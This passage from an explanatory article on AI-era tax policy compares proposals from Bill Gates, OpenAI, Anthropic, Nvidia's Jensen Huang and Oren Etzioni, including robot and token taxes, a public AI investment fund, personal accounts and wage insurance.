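According to *Bill Gates Has Some Harsh Words for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez’s Tax Plan* (Morris, 2019), Gates supported higher taxes on the rich but thought plans aimed at the very top incomes were too extreme and could lead people to avoid tax by moving money offshore. He named no rate in his recent remarks, so it is hard to tell whether he would now accept a tax he would once have called extreme.

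### A public stake in AI companies

OpenAI proposes a national investment fund that would share AI's gains directly with citizens. According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would provide some of the starting money. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI, then pay the returns to citizens. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

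Avoidance would be difficult once the fund owned the shares, and companies would still be free to use AI wherever it was useful. But replacing payroll tax would take a great deal of capital. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $268 billion to match FICA on a million jobs paying $70,000 a year.

Anthropic prefers personal investment accounts, which the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies. The government already opens accounts for children, and Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could use the money for retraining or moving. Anthropic admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to help with near-term job losses. An account that started with $1,000 and earned 5% a year after inflation would hold about $1,629 after ten years, less than three weeks of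 the $50,000 worker's take-home pay.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI called for "increasing reliance on capital-based revenues", such as higher taxes on corporate income and on capital gains at the top (Fortune, 2026). The paper also suggests special measures for lasting returns from AI. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that the paper pairs these with incentives linked to wages. Of the paper's ideas, a tax on automated labor is the closest to Gates's.

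OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the paper is not a draft law. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

OpenAI has a stake in which of these ideas Congress chooses. A higher corporate tax would cost it little as long as it makes no profit, but a tax on automated labor could reduce its sales. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies might help OpenAI raise money, although it would also give the public part of any future gains. Fortune (2026) reports that critics doubted the company's motives and called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

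Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a token tax on AI companies, including his own, in May 2025, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025). In January 2026 he called for a progressive tax that could be general or aimed at AI companies' profits. Fortune reports that he urged billionaires to support a well-designed version because otherwise they would get a bad one.

By June, Amodei was connecting new taxes to a more severe outcome, a permanent drop in the demand for labor. If AI caused that, he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a universal basic income. In the meantime he prefers incentives to keep people employed. Like Gates, he would accept some inefficiency in return, because he expects AI to make the economy much more productive.

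Anthropic's June framework makes the timing more explicit by tying its proposals to unemployment. At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends measures such as investment accounts and retention credits. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits and support rules to slow displacement, as long as they applied to every company. It considers new taxes, including capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, only if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario.

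Unemployment is 4.1%, so Anthropic is not asking Congress for any of these taxes now. Waiting has some merit, since AI has not yet noticeably reduced total employment. It also benefits Anthropic, which would pay much of a token tax, though the company acknowledged in 2025 that taxes on tokens and computing would reduce its revenue and profits and said they deserved serious study anyway. The risk of waiting is that payroll tax revenue could fall long before unemployment reached a record, for instance if displaced workers found only low-paid jobs. Anthropic does recommend watching wages and labor's share of income as well as unemployment.

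Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is more openly opposed to taxing AI use. Fortune (2026) reports that he is "perfectly fine" with taxing the ultra-wealthy more but disagrees with Gates about taxing robots and tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI, so a tax on AI use would probably reduce its sales. But Huang is very rich, so he would have to pay the tax he accepts.

### Etzioni's alternative

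Etzioni supports Gates's robot tax but rejects the token tax, the proposal for new AI institutions and much of the Human Reserved idea.

He thinks new institutions would take too long to build, while existing agencies could act now. The Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI in diagnosis, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue AI-enabled fraud. Bank regulators can make clear that a bank may not deny a mortgage just because a model recommended denial. These measures would protect consumers, but none of those agencies deals with lost jobs or payroll tax. On those issues, his reasoning supports a charge the IRS could collect using payroll records it already has.

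Etzioni's alternative is to tax labor and capital equally, then spend the proceeds on retraining and pay top-ups. If Congress equalized the taxes by cutting payroll tax to match the tax on machines, there would be no proceeds to spend. If it taxed only robots, the tax would miss the office jobs that young people seem to be losing, which Etzioni describes as the main damage so far. He would need a tax that also covered software, such as a charge on lost payroll, which wouldn't require counting tokens.

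Topping up pay could be fairly cheap. If a displaced worker's salary fell from $50,000 to $40,000 in a new job, covering half the difference would cost $5,000 a year, less than the $7,650 FICA charge on the machine that replaced her. Anthropic's framework recommends a similar policy, called wage insurance, with limits on how much workers receive and for how long. It cites US evidence that wage insurance helped more people find work and paid for itself through higher income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.
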